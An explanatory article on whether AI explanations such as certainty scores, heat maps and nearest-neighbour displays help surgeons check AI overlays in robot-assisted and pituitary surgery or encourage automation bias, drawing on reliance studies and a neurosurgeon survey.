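# Explanations from AI in robot-assisted surgery: do they help surgeons check suggestions, or encourage over-reliance?

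## Surgical robots, AI suggestions and automation bias

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon works through a machine instead of holding the instruments. The surgeon usually sits at a console a few steps from the patient, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the body and moves a pair of hand controls. Robotic arms at the operating table repeat those movements with small instruments inserted through short incisions. The picture passes through a computer before it reaches the surgeon, so software can add to it. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now outline an organ on the live image, colour the tissue the surgeon should leave alone, or propose where to cut. Some programs also show how certain the output is, or which part of the image it is based on. Developers hope these displays will help surgeons catch the AI's mistakes, but they could also make those mistakes more convincing.

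### Who moves the instruments

Most surgical robots are less autonomous than the word "robot" suggests. On the da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from the console and remains responsible for the procedure, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. The machine carries out the surgeon's hand movements but does not choose them.

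Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, put numbers on this. They screened 37,981 records from databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that clears medical devices for sale, and found 49 distinct surgical robots. They graded each one on a five-level scale:

- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon is in continuous control. 42 robots.
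- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot can run a preprogrammed action for one specific task. 4 robots.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot can also generate a plan for the individual patient. 3 robots, used for milling bone, taking prostate biopsies and harvesting hair follicles.
- Levels 4 and 5, high and full autonomy: the robot works through a procedure with little or no human involvement. None.

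Sources differ in how they define these grades and apply the upper levels. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022) uses a version of the scale that starts at level 0. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes the bone as a programmed sequence once the surgeon has validated the plan. It also puts laser eye surgery at level 4. Both sources put most of what hospitals call robotic surgery at level 1.

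Lee and colleagues point out that level 2 and level 3 robots both limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should do. This shared requirement matters more to the question of over-reliance than a robot's exact level, because safety depends on how well the surgeon judges the computer's proposals before the robot carries them out.

Robots have gone further in laboratories, where Nordqvist describes one at Johns Hopkins University that in 2025 carried out the 17 tasks of a gallbladder removal on eight gallbladders without a failure. The organs were outside any living body, so nothing bled or moved with breathing. Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, mostly by steering the camera. About 62% of the evaluations used artificial models of the body, and the rest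 used simulations or tissue outside the body. In the operating theatre, AI mostly affects the patient through a surgeon who has looked at its output and accepted it.

### Five kinds of suggestion

A suggestion is any AI output that a surgeon may follow or ignore during an operation. For instance, the AI may outline an anatomical structure to show where it lies. An outline or coloured area that the AI draws on the live surgical image is called an overlay. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review of AI in the operating room, gives the example of a model that recognises anatomy during surgery on the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain.

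Marking safe and unsafe zones goes further, because it amounts to advice about where to cut. The same review lists a model for gallbladder removal that sorts the visible tissue into "go" and "no-go" areas. The review also reports that developers have trained such models on too few cases, often only dozens, which limits how well they work for new patients and hospitals and gives a reason to expect errors.

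Warnings are the third kind. According to Lee and colleagues, the maker of Senhance, a robot for abdominal surgery, advertises software that automatically identifies "structures of anatomy, safety hazards and more". They also found that Senhance was one of only two robots whose FDA filings reported machine learning. The machine-learning functions they describe for Senhance are more modest than the advertisement suggests. They line up the patient with the system, move the camera and measure in three dimensions. Unlike an outline, a warning appears only when the software detects something, so a surgeon may come to read the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

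HYDROS, a robot from the American company PROCEPT BioRobotics, provides examples of the last two kinds, instrument position and a cutting plan. It treats benign prostate enlargement by cutting away the obstructing tissue with a water jet. An ultrasound probe in the rectum images the prostate, and a handpiece with the nozzle enters through the urethra.

According to the clearance summary that the FDA (2025) published for HYDROS, the urologist can plan the treatment by hand or switch on an optional feature called FirstAssist AI. With the feature on, the software marks the nozzle's position and the boundary of the prostate on the cross-sectional ultrasound view. On the lengthwise view it places four landmarks: the start of the treatment, the neck of the bladder, the middle of the prostate and the end of the treatment. The surgeon can move any of them. A physician authorises the treatment on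 the surgeon's touchscreen or with a button on the motor unit, and the jet cuts up to 24.3 millimetres into the tissue.

According to PROCEPT BioRobotics (2024), the AI can "suggest an optimal treatment plan", and the robot then "executes the surgeon-defined treatment plan". The suggested plan becomes the surgeon's when the surgeon approves it. This approval is a real check if the urologist compares each landmark with the ultrasound image. But a urologist who only glances at four plausible marks and presses the button has in effect let the software define the plan, and the record of the operation may look the same in both cases.

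The FDA's description of FirstAssist AI mentions no certainty score and no reasons beside the landmarks. Urologists have to check the landmarks against the ultrasound image, which the intended users must already know how to read. In July 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a further version with expanded automatic registration, which aligns the image with the machine. The summary lists simulated use and cadaver tests among the evidence, but it doesn't include the figure one would want, which is how often urologists notice a misplaced landmark.

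### Explanations and automation bias

In the broad sense, an explanation is anything shown with a suggestion to help the user judge whether to follow it. In the narrow sense, it gives a reason for the suggestion. Suppose software outlines an artery on the surgeon's screen. A label reading "92% certain" is an explanation only in the broad sense, because it gives the model's confidence but no reason for the outline. A heat map of the image regions that most influenced the outline is also an explanation in the narrow sense, as is a sentence citing the vessel's branching.

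*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes displays that show what the advice is based on from displays that show how likely it is to be correct. A broad definition of "explanation" that covers both suits surgery better, since a surgeon would use either display for the same purpose. But a finding about certainty labels may not hold for heat maps, so the kind of explanation participants saw matters when interpreting each experiment.

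Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe both errors in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A surgeon makes an error of commission by cutting along a line that the software has marked as safe, even though the tissue there looks wrong. An error of omission occurs when a surgeon misses a small vessel they would normally have spotted, because they have stopped looking for vessels that the software usually flags.

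Their review covers 35 studies from several fields, with 19,774 participants. Citing earlier research, they report that people tend to trust automation too much when its output is hard to verify and when they have little attention to spare. Both conditions could easily arise at a surgical console, where the surgeon is already busy with the operation and fat or blood may hide the structure under an outline. They also report that as a system becomes more accurate, users trust it more and check it less.

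Over-reliance means following wrong suggestions, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. Both describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude that may not match what a person does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, observe that a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without having assessed its advice. Surgeons' questionnaire ratings of their own trust therefore cannot establish whether they followed the right suggestions. Even trust calibration, the degree to which a user's trust matches the system's actual reliability from case to case, is useful only when the user acts on it.

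Over-reliance does not always involve automation bias. If the AI draws a wrong outline over a vessel that nobody could see, a surgeon who follows it has not ignored contrary evidence, because there was none. A good explanation could supply that evidence, which extra vigilance could not. For example, a low certainty score over that stretch of the outline might be the only sign of a problem on the screen.

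### How to measure the effect

Judging an explanation by whether surgeons make more correct decisions with it than without it can be badly misleading, as a little algebra shows.

Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right. Let *a* be the share of right suggestions that the surgeon accepts, and *r* the share of wrong suggestions that the surgeon rejects. If every wrong acceptance and every wrong rejection counts as an error, and nothing else does, then

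accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

The first term counts correct suggestions that the surgeon accepts, and the second counts wrong suggestions that the surgeon rejects. When the AI is accurate, *p* is close to 1 and the second term has almost no weight, even though *r* measures whether the surgeon catches mistakes.

In an invented example, 90 of every 100 suggestions are right. Without an explanation, the surgeon accepts 90% of the right suggestions and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, the surgeon accepts 98% of the right suggestions but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones. With an explanation that supports checking, the surgeon accepts slightly fewer of the right suggestions (88%) but rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

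| Per 100 suggestions | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that supports checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 81 | 88.2 | 79.2 |
| Right, rejected | 9 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Wrong, rejected | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Wrong, accepted | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 91.2% | 87.2% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy from 87% to 91.2%, but it also raises the number of wrong suggestions that the surgeon accepts from 4 to 7 per 100. The explanation that supports checking halves that number and changes accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Reporting only accuracy would make the persuasive explanation look better, although it is the worse choice, at least for operations where following a bad suggestion does serious harm.

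At *p* = 0.9, one percentage point of *a* adds as much to the score as nine points of *r*. A surgeon who accepted everything without looking would score 90%, better than the 87% of the surgeon who was trying to check. The score also ignores how much harm each error does. Rejecting a right outline may add a minute of dissection, whereas accepting a wrong one may injure the patient's bile duct. In the example, the persuasive explanation does more harm than good if a wrong acceptance is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, as is surely the case for many surgical errors.

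The gap between the two acceptance rates is more informative. A gap of zero means the surgeon cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and accuracy can rise even while the gap shrinks. Without an explanation, the surgeon in the example accepts 90% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. The persuasive explanation narrows the gap to 28 points (98% against 70%), and the explanation that supports checking widens it to 68 (88% against 20%).

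*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) formalises, for decision-making in general, how people's reliance on AI advice relates to the quality of their decisions. An earlier paper by Schoeffer, *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, shows that people can raise their expected accuracy by following more of the advice, without getting better at recognising which advice is wrong. Two interventions can produce the same gain in accuracy even if one makes people follow the AI more and the other makes them follow it less.

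Real experiments also show this pattern, though the clearest come from outside medicine. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right three times in four. Written explanations made their decisions more accurate. The researchers then measured separately how often people followed right advice and how often they overrode wrong advice, and found that the gain came from compliance. The explanations made participants follow the AI more whether or not it was right, which is enough to raise accuracy when the AI is usually right. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), also not a study of surgery, accuracy hardly differed between three conditions (65.9%, 65.5% and 66.9%). However, participants seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations when they were also shown predicted outcomes, which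 a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed.

So an explanation that supports checking must raise *r* without lowering *a* by much. To test this, a study needs enough wrong suggestions. With *p* at 0.9, a surgeon who sees 50 suggestions gets only five wrong ones, and a single lapse lowers that surgeon's *r* by 20 percentage points. Experimenters can add more errors, but surgeons who see frequent mistakes may become warier than they would be with a system that seldom fails.

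The formula has other limits in surgery. It assumes that a surgeon who rejects a wrong suggestion then does the right thing, but a surgeon may replace a bad outline with another bad one. It covers errors of omission only if the absence of a warning counts as a suggestion that there is nothing to worry about. In that case, *r* includes the hazards that the software missed and the surgeon noticed unaided. An outline can also be partly right, so researchers who study outlines often measure how much the surgeon's version overlaps with the correct one instead of counting acceptances.

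Timing also affects how well researchers can measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective data. Twenty used a multi-step design, which typically has people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice, so the researcher can observe what the advice changed. An overlay on a live surgical image is visible from the start, so if the surgeon cuts along its edge, researchers can't be sure whether the surgeon followed the outline or would have cut there anyway. Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on novices, so the best-developed measures come mainly from people who have far less at stake than a surgeon and need to know less.

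### What surgeons expect from these tools

Few surgeons have had the chance to over-rely on AI during an operation. For *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 surgeons in 19 countries. They began with participants in a course in Utrecht in March 2026, who passed the questionnaire on to colleagues. The respondents looked at still images from robot-assisted removals of the oesophagus, with and without an AI overlay, but only 12 of them usually operate with a robot. Most use conventional keyhole instruments.

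Of the 53 surgeons, 42 (79.2%) had never used an AI tool during surgery, and just one used such tools often. Even so, 40 (75.5%) agreed that they would be confident relying on AI tools that had passed clinical validation, and nobody strongly disagreed. At least 29 surgeons, more than half, were therefore confident about relying on such tools despite never having used one in an operation. Experience made no detectable difference to that confidence, but each experience group had only 15 to 21 people, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

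The 75.5% may reflect reasonable trust rather than over-reliance, because the question was about validated tools. The question also measured attitudes, and the respondents had either attended a course on minimally invasive techniques or knew someone who had. Of these respondents, 83% rated their own knowledge of surgical AI as average or worse. We can't infer anything about *a* or *r* from their answers.

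The surgeons rated the tools' usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Anatomy recognition averaged 4.57 and detection of structures at risk 4.45, compared with 3.94 for an assistant that combines images and language, 3.51 for guidance on decisions and 3.36 for recognition of the current surgical step. Badaloni and colleagues conclude that surgeons want assistance but prefer to make the decisions themselves. But an outline of a nerve, or a warning beside one, also shapes the decision about where to cut. It appears on the same screen, and at the same moment, as the tissue the surgeon would need to examine to check it.

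## Why an explanation might help a surgeon check a suggestion, or discourage checking

Researchers disagree about how explanations affect a doctor's judgement. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) describes two opposing sides and attributes their unresolved dispute partly to a lack of data. A single hypothetical case makes the arguments easier to compare.

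Suppose a surgeon is removing a pituitary tumour through the nose. The two internal carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run on either side of the gland, and bone hides them from the camera. The surgeon has to open the bone between them, and cutting either one can cause a stroke or death. Software outlines both arteries on the live image but places the left outline two millimetres too far from the midline, so a strip of artery on the inner side, where the surgeon is working, falls outside the outline and looks safe. Surgeons usually do this operation with hand-held instruments, but an overlay on a robot's console would raise the same problem.

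### The argument from independent checking

Brandenburg, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2025) write in *Can surgeons trust AI?* that surgeons need to be able to rely on a recommendation with confidence because they often can't stop to question it. They think the model need not be perfectly accurate, provided the surgeon understands why it produced its output and sees how uncertain that output is. They want displays to flag uncertain cases, which would support the surgeon's "right to be skeptical". They also suggest showing similar past patients and whether the model's predictions for them came true. Their paper is a brief overview and reports no experiment.

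Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Algorithm*, a review of explainable AI in surgery, argue that an explanation might help with checking because surgeons know things about the anatomy, the patient and the course of the operation that no algorithm fully captures. A surgeon who sees the grounds for a suggestion can compare them with that knowledge. For instance, if software recommends moving the line of a resection, a heat map lets the surgeon judge whether the recommendation makes clinical sense.

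In the carotid case, the surgeon may remember from the scan taken before the operation that this patient's left artery bends towards the midline. The model works only from the camera image. If the display shows that the model used a groove in the bone to place the edge, the surgeon can recognise that the groove is misleading in this patient and reject the outline. The explanation helps here only because the surgeon has evidence that the model lacks. A surgeon who relied on the same groove would make the same mistake.

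People may also rely too little on a suggestion that comes without reasons. Hildt describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests, without explaining why. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of explanation could have contributed to this under-reliance. Nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons, though, and the software's many false alarms could also explain it.

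The argument from independent checking holds only if explanations are faithful, meaning that they show what drove the model's output. If the heat map highlights the groove when the output depended on glare from the camera's lamp, the surgeon is assessing the wrong evidence. Researchers have to test faithfulness for each model and each explanation method.

The surgeon must also be able to read the explanation in time. Lopes and colleagues prefer visual aids to text because surgeons often make decisions in seconds. They acknowledge that heat maps can be noisy and that some common methods need too much computing for live use, and they warn that explainable AI is "not a magic bullet" for trust. Brandenburg and colleagues give the shortage of time as a reason to provide explanations, but surgeons who are short of time may not study them.

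### The competence-signal argument

Critics of explanations think that people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. A system that gives reasons looks competent, so people check it less. In the research Romeo and Conti reviewed, some users take an explanation as an endorsement of the system instead of examining it. Others use it as a shortcut, for example by looking only at the areas a heat map highlights. Longer explanations tend to seem more plausible, and complicated ones take attention away from the decision.

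Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. This finding concerns trust, so it doesn't show that anyone checked less, but it is evidence against the idea that people read explanations critically. Afroogh and colleagues also warn of illusory understanding, in which people overestimate how much an explanation has taught them. Heat maps can lead to this because they show which region mattered but not why, and pathologists have made their own assumptions about the reason. When a radiologist is deciding whether to biopsy a breast lesion, even a good heat map only highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found.

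The same thing could happen with the carotid outline. The heat map highlights the bone covering the artery, where the surgeon would also have looked. The surgeon concludes that the model has reasoned as a surgeon would and drills up to the line, even though nothing in the map was relevant to the two millimetres.

Afroogh and colleagues doubt that better design can fix this. They argue that an explanation simple enough to follow leaves out or distorts what a complex model does, and that a faithful one is too complex to follow. They would rather have experts test a model's outputs and certify its performance. Doctors similarly used paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

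Certification would give the surgeon a good estimate of *p*, the share of suggestions that are right, but it wouldn't show whether the outline now on the screen is one of the wrong ones. The critique by Afroogh and colleagues also applies only to after-the-fact accounts of how a model reached its output. A certainty map, which colours each point of the image by the model's confidence, doesn't give such an account. It could still make the system look competent, but the dilemma between simple and faithful explanations applies to it much less.

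### Checking as a choice with costs and benefits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, try to reconcile the two sides by treating over-reliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or simply accept it, and tends to pick whichever option seems most worth the effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough compared with the other options.

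Vasconcelos and colleagues state this in words, but a simple inequality captures much of it. A surgeon has reason to check a suggestion when

(1 − *p*) · *d* · *H* > *c*

Here *d* is the chance that a check exposes a wrong suggestion, *H* is the harm of following one, and *c* is the time and effort that checking takes. The surgeon acts on estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong.

Supporters of explanations expect them to raise *d* or lower *c*, while critics expect them to lower the surgeon's estimate of 1 − *p*, the share of suggestions that are wrong. One display can do both. Suppose a surgeon thinks one outline in ten is wrong, and a fluent explanation persuades them that it is only one in 100. If *d* and *H* stay the same, the left side shrinks to a tenth, and *c* would have to shrink by the same factor for checking to seem as worthwhile as before.

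Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, recruited online to solve mazes. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time, suggested one. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the path made no detectable difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") did no better or worse than no explanation. This counts somewhat against the competence-signal argument, since the mere presence of an explanation did not make people more trusting. In an exploratory test, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong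 answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

If this last result holds in surgery, the enormous *H* might lead surgeons to check carefully, but *c* is also higher in an operating theatre, because looking away from the instruments is itself risky. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to high-stakes work. They also note that they used ideal explanations and did not test the kind of heat maps common in image analysis.

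Finding the carotid artery is also hard for a different reason than solving a maze. A large maze takes a long time to search, but all its walls are visible, so highlighting the path spares the user the search. The carotid is hard to locate because bone covers it. An explanation based only on the same camera image can't show the artery under the bone, so the method that worked best in the mazes may have no equivalent for finding the carotid.

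An explanation that is easier to understand does not necessarily make the answer easier to check. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with 274 people, again outside surgery. One showed the features that influenced the model's prediction, another showed similar examples, and the third combined them. None improved reliance compared with advice alone. The explanations that included examples appeared to make the model's predictions easier to interpret, but they were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

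### Explanations that make the answer easier to verify

Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) develop this distinction in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They draw on problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two linked points match may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each link once. The highlighted maze path is also quick to check. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer, and that description can look just as sensible when the answer is wrong.

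Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. The explanation did so in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, when the results were already public. Four of the five studies with a gain also involved answering questions, and the fifth was the maze study. The only medical task, choosing a treatment for sepsis, was among the 21 without a gain.

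Another of Fok and Weld's maze examples is closer to the carotid problem. A maze has three exits, and the question is which is nearest. A path to the recommended exit proves that it is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict, but have not tested, that showing the shortest path to every exit would help. Similarly, the surgeon needs to know whether the artery's edge lies on the line or two millimetres further in, and evidence for the line alone does little to answer that. A display might be more useful if it also drew the innermost edge consistent with the image, so that the surgeon could compare the two.

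Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an obvious mistake, as when a lung cancer model highlights a blemish outside the lung. They think this seldom helps, because models often make wrong predictions for reasons that look plausible. A model can also outline an artery correctly for bad reasons, and a surgeon who rejects the outline because of them has to find the artery without it.

For a single decision, they consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. A sentence that points the surgeon to a bony landmark showing the artery's true edge is useful even if the landmark played no part in the model's output. Faithfulness matters more when the surgeon rejects an outline because the reasons given for it look wrong, since that inference fails if those weren't the model's real reasons.

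### What three displays would let the surgeon check

The times here are rough estimates. A surgeon could take in a heat map in a second or two, although its colours might cover tissue the surgeon needs to see. If the brightest area lay over a pool of blood or an instrument, the surgeon would have good reason to distrust the outline. But a heat map marks broad regions, so the area around the carotid would probably look much the same whether the outline was in the right place or two millimetres off.

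A sentence such as "The artery lies under the bony bulge to the left of the gland" takes about three seconds to read, and finding the bulge takes a few more. But the sentence is true whether the outline is correct or misplaced. A more exact sentence, stating that the inner edge follows a particular groove, would give the surgeon something to test against the scan. Testing it might take ten seconds or more, and the surgeon would have to look away from the instruments for part of that time.

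A certainty map could show within a second or so that the inner edge is doubtful, though not which way the line is wrong or by how much. The map doesn't verify the outline, but it can show the surgeon where to check it, for example by holding a Doppler probe, a small ultrasound instrument that detects flowing blood, against the bone at that spot for perhaps half a minute. In the inequality, the map raises the surgeon's estimate of 1 − *p* for one stretch of the outline and lowers it for the rest. If the model marks a wrong inner edge as certain, the map directs the surgeon away from the place that most needs the probe.

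### Whether surgeons learn which explanations to distrust

A surgeon who uses the same system many times might notice that its heat maps look equally convincing when the outlines are wrong. If surgeons learn this, the argument that explanations discourage checking by signalling competence is much weaker. Romeo and Conti report that experts adjust their trust over time, but that first impressions have a strong effect. Early successes make people tolerant of later errors, and early failures can leave lasting distrust. These changes affect trust in the whole system, whereas the surgeon needs to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Romeo and Conti also cite research in which feedback designed to calibrate trust did not help people recognise wrong recommendations.

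Surgeons can learn from the AI's errors only if they find out about them. In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave participants practice rounds with the AI and told them immediately whether each answer was right. But a surgeon who stops well short of the outline may never discover that it was two millimetres off. If one outline in 50 is misplaced and the surgeon finds out about half of those, they will discover an average of one error per 100 outlines.

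Faithfulness also matters more over many operations than in a single decision. Fok and Weld acknowledge that faithful explanations may help people better understand what an AI can do. If a heat map does not reflect what drove the output, a surgeon who studies every known mistake may still learn a pattern that fails in the next patient.

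## Five ways of explaining an AI outline to pituitary surgeons

The misplaced carotid outline was an invented example, but research groups are building overlays for pituitary surgery, and one group has asked neurosurgeons which explanations they would want alongside the overlays. In this operation, surgeons pass an endoscope (a thin camera) and long instruments through the nostrils, cross an air-filled cavity in the skull and open the sella, the pocket of bone that holds the pituitary gland. The instruments are hand-held, so this is not robotic surgery.

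The bone that hides the carotid arteries also covers the optic nerves, and damage to these nerves can cause blindness. Surgeons must infer the positions of the arteries and nerves from imprints on the bone's surface, as Mao, Das and colleagues (2024) explain in *PitSurgRT*. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, add that the imprints vary from person to person and that tumours or earlier operations can distort them. Surgeons can check their position with a tracked pointer linked to a scan from before the operation, but this interrupts the work, and the scan doesn't show tissue that has since moved. An overlay uses the video the surgeon is already watching, but it has to be precise. Mao and colleagues estimate that one pixel in their images covers about 0.05 millimetres, so an outline two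 millimetres out of place is off by only about 40 pixels in a picture 1,280 pixels wide.

### From pixels to an outline

A model learns from outlines that people have drawn, so even the edge treated as correct is partly a matter of judgement. For the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, trainee neurosurgeons outlined the sella on 640 images from 64 operations, and two consultants corrected the outlines with access to the full videos. On a sample of 20 images, two consultants' outlines overlapped with a Dice score of 0.85, and two trainees' with 0.76.

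During an operation, the model takes a video frame and passes it through layers of small filters. These pick out edges and textures first and larger patterns later, at ever lower resolution. Further layers combine the patterns into a raw score, *z*, for each possible label at each point of the image, such as sella, carotid or background. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

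probability of a label = exp(*z* of that label) ÷ sum of exp(*z*) over all labels

If a pixel has a raw score of 2 for sella, 1 for carotid and 0 for background, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The pixel gets the most probable label, here sella. In Mao and colleagues' model, the software does this at a quarter of the original width and height and then enlarges the result. Neighbouring pixels with the same label form a region, and the software draws a line around it.

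A model that treats every frame separately can produce an outline that jumps from frame to frame. In *ConsisTNet* (Mao, Das and colleagues, 2025), the model processes three successive frames together, which raised the overlap between sella outlines in consecutive frames from a Dice score of 0.91 to 0.93.

The sella is much easier to outline than the carotid arteries. Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, tested their model on 13 patients before using it in the operating theatre. It scored 0.86 for the sella and 0.22 for the carotids. It found only 14% of the carotid pixels, and barely half of the pixels it labelled as carotid were correct. The team retrained the model during the trial.

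*F2PASeg* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which assembled images from 120 operations, reports a much better score of 0.78 for the bony bulge over the carotid. But its model received a box around each structure every ten frames, which showed it roughly where to look. Two models without boxes scored 0.01 and 0.02 on the same structure. The bulge also appears in far fewer of the images than the sella does, so models have less to learn from.

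An outline discards the probability assigned to each pixel. A pixel with a 51% probability of being sella and one with a 99% probability both end up inside the same outline, so the surgeon can't tell them apart.

### How software produces the five displays

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) asked neurosurgeons to compare five displays that could accompany such an outline. Two of them, the certainty score and the certainty map, show some of the probabilities that the outline leaves out.

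To calculate the certainty score used in the first-in-human study, the software averages the sella probabilities of all the pixels it has labelled as sella, and does the same for the carotids. It repeats the calculation 24 times a second, smooths the result so that the number doesn't flicker, and shows it beside the name of the structure, as in "Sella: 92%".

An average can hide uncertainty in the part of the outline that matters. Suppose the model labels 10,000 pixels as carotid, with a probability of 95% for 9,500 of them and 55% for the 500 along the inner edge, nearest the drill. The score is 93%, although the model's labels along that edge are little better than guesses. The score also leaves out every pixel that the model failed to label as carotid, so the strip of artery outside the outline in the invented case would not affect it. This omission is serious when the model's main fault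 is missing the artery, as it was in the test on 13 patients.

A certainty map shows the probabilities point by point, without averaging. The version in the survey used dark blue for strong certainty and yellow-green for uncertainty. Some developers instead colour each pixel by its entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when every label is equally likely. Either map would show the weak inner edge. It could also hint at the missed strip, where the model might have given carotid a 40% probability, but only if the colours extend beyond the outline.

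To make a saliency map, the software works backwards from the output. Grad-CAM, a common method, measures how much the score for a structure would change with small changes in each pattern detected by one of the model's late layers. It weights the patterns by that effect, adds them up and stretches the result over the image. The map might show that the output depended on an instrument or a reflection, but it contains no measure of certainty. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence for brain tumor MRI*, a review of AI for brain scans, describes many such methods as after-the-fact approximations that nobody has validated as causal explanations.

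A scene similarity score compares the whole image with the images used in training. One way to compute it is to record the activity of a late layer of the network as a list of numbers and measure how close that list is to the lists from the training images. A low score can warn the surgeon that the camera, the bleeding or the anatomy is unlike anything in the training images, but it can't show which of several outlines to distrust. The score can also be falsely high, because a network may give an unfamiliar image almost the same list of numbers as a familiar one. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem as feature collapse.

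The nearest neighbours display uses the same comparison but shows the closest training images. The survey's version showed two, each with its similarity score. A surgeon can judge the resemblance directly, and might notice that both earlier patients had normal bone whereas the current patient has had surgery before. But neither image shows where the artery runs in the current patient.

### What 47 neurosurgeons preferred

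Forty-seven neurosurgeons completed the survey, 33 of them from the UK or the US. Participants needed at least a year's experience of the operation, and 32 were consultants or attending surgeons. Only six said they used AI in robot-assisted surgery. All 47 saw the same still image with outlines on it, alongside one display at a time in random order. The researchers drew the displays with presentation and image-editing software and chose values that looked plausible, so none of the displays came from a model.

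The surgeons rated how much they agreed with five statements about each display, on a scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. The table gives the mean rating across all five statements and the results for three of them.

| Display | Mean satisfaction | Shows how accurate the AI is | Has enough detail | Useful for my goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.96 |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
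| Scene similarity score | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.51 | 3.70 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.74 | 3.49 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.64 | 3.38 |

The certainty map and the certainty score did significantly better than the other three displays and did not differ significantly from each other. The surgeons also ranked all five displays together with the plain overlay, and placed the scene similarity score significantly above it. Neither the saliency map nor the nearest neighbours ranked significantly above the plain overlay. The difference was close to nil for the nearest neighbours but moderate for the saliency map, so a larger survey might have confirmed a small advantage for the saliency map.

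Some surgeons liked the certainty map because it showed where to take more care or bring in another instrument, such as a Doppler probe. Others found it "too busy" or thought it would block their view, and several doubted that coloured maps belong in a live operation. The certainty score was quick to read, which one respondent thought would help a tired surgeon. But it was "difficult to look away from the camera to read the numbers", and a single number could not show which part of the outline was doubtful.

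One surgeon observed that the saliency map highlighted the most obvious landmarks more than the transitional areas between structures, where the danger is greatest. Another pointed out that it didn't show the model's confidence. For nearest neighbours, respondents thought one similarity score for a whole scene was too general and three pictures at once would be confusing. They also worried that two scenes could look alike but differ in a small way that matters to the surgeon. Some thought nearest neighbours could help teach trainees how anatomy varies.

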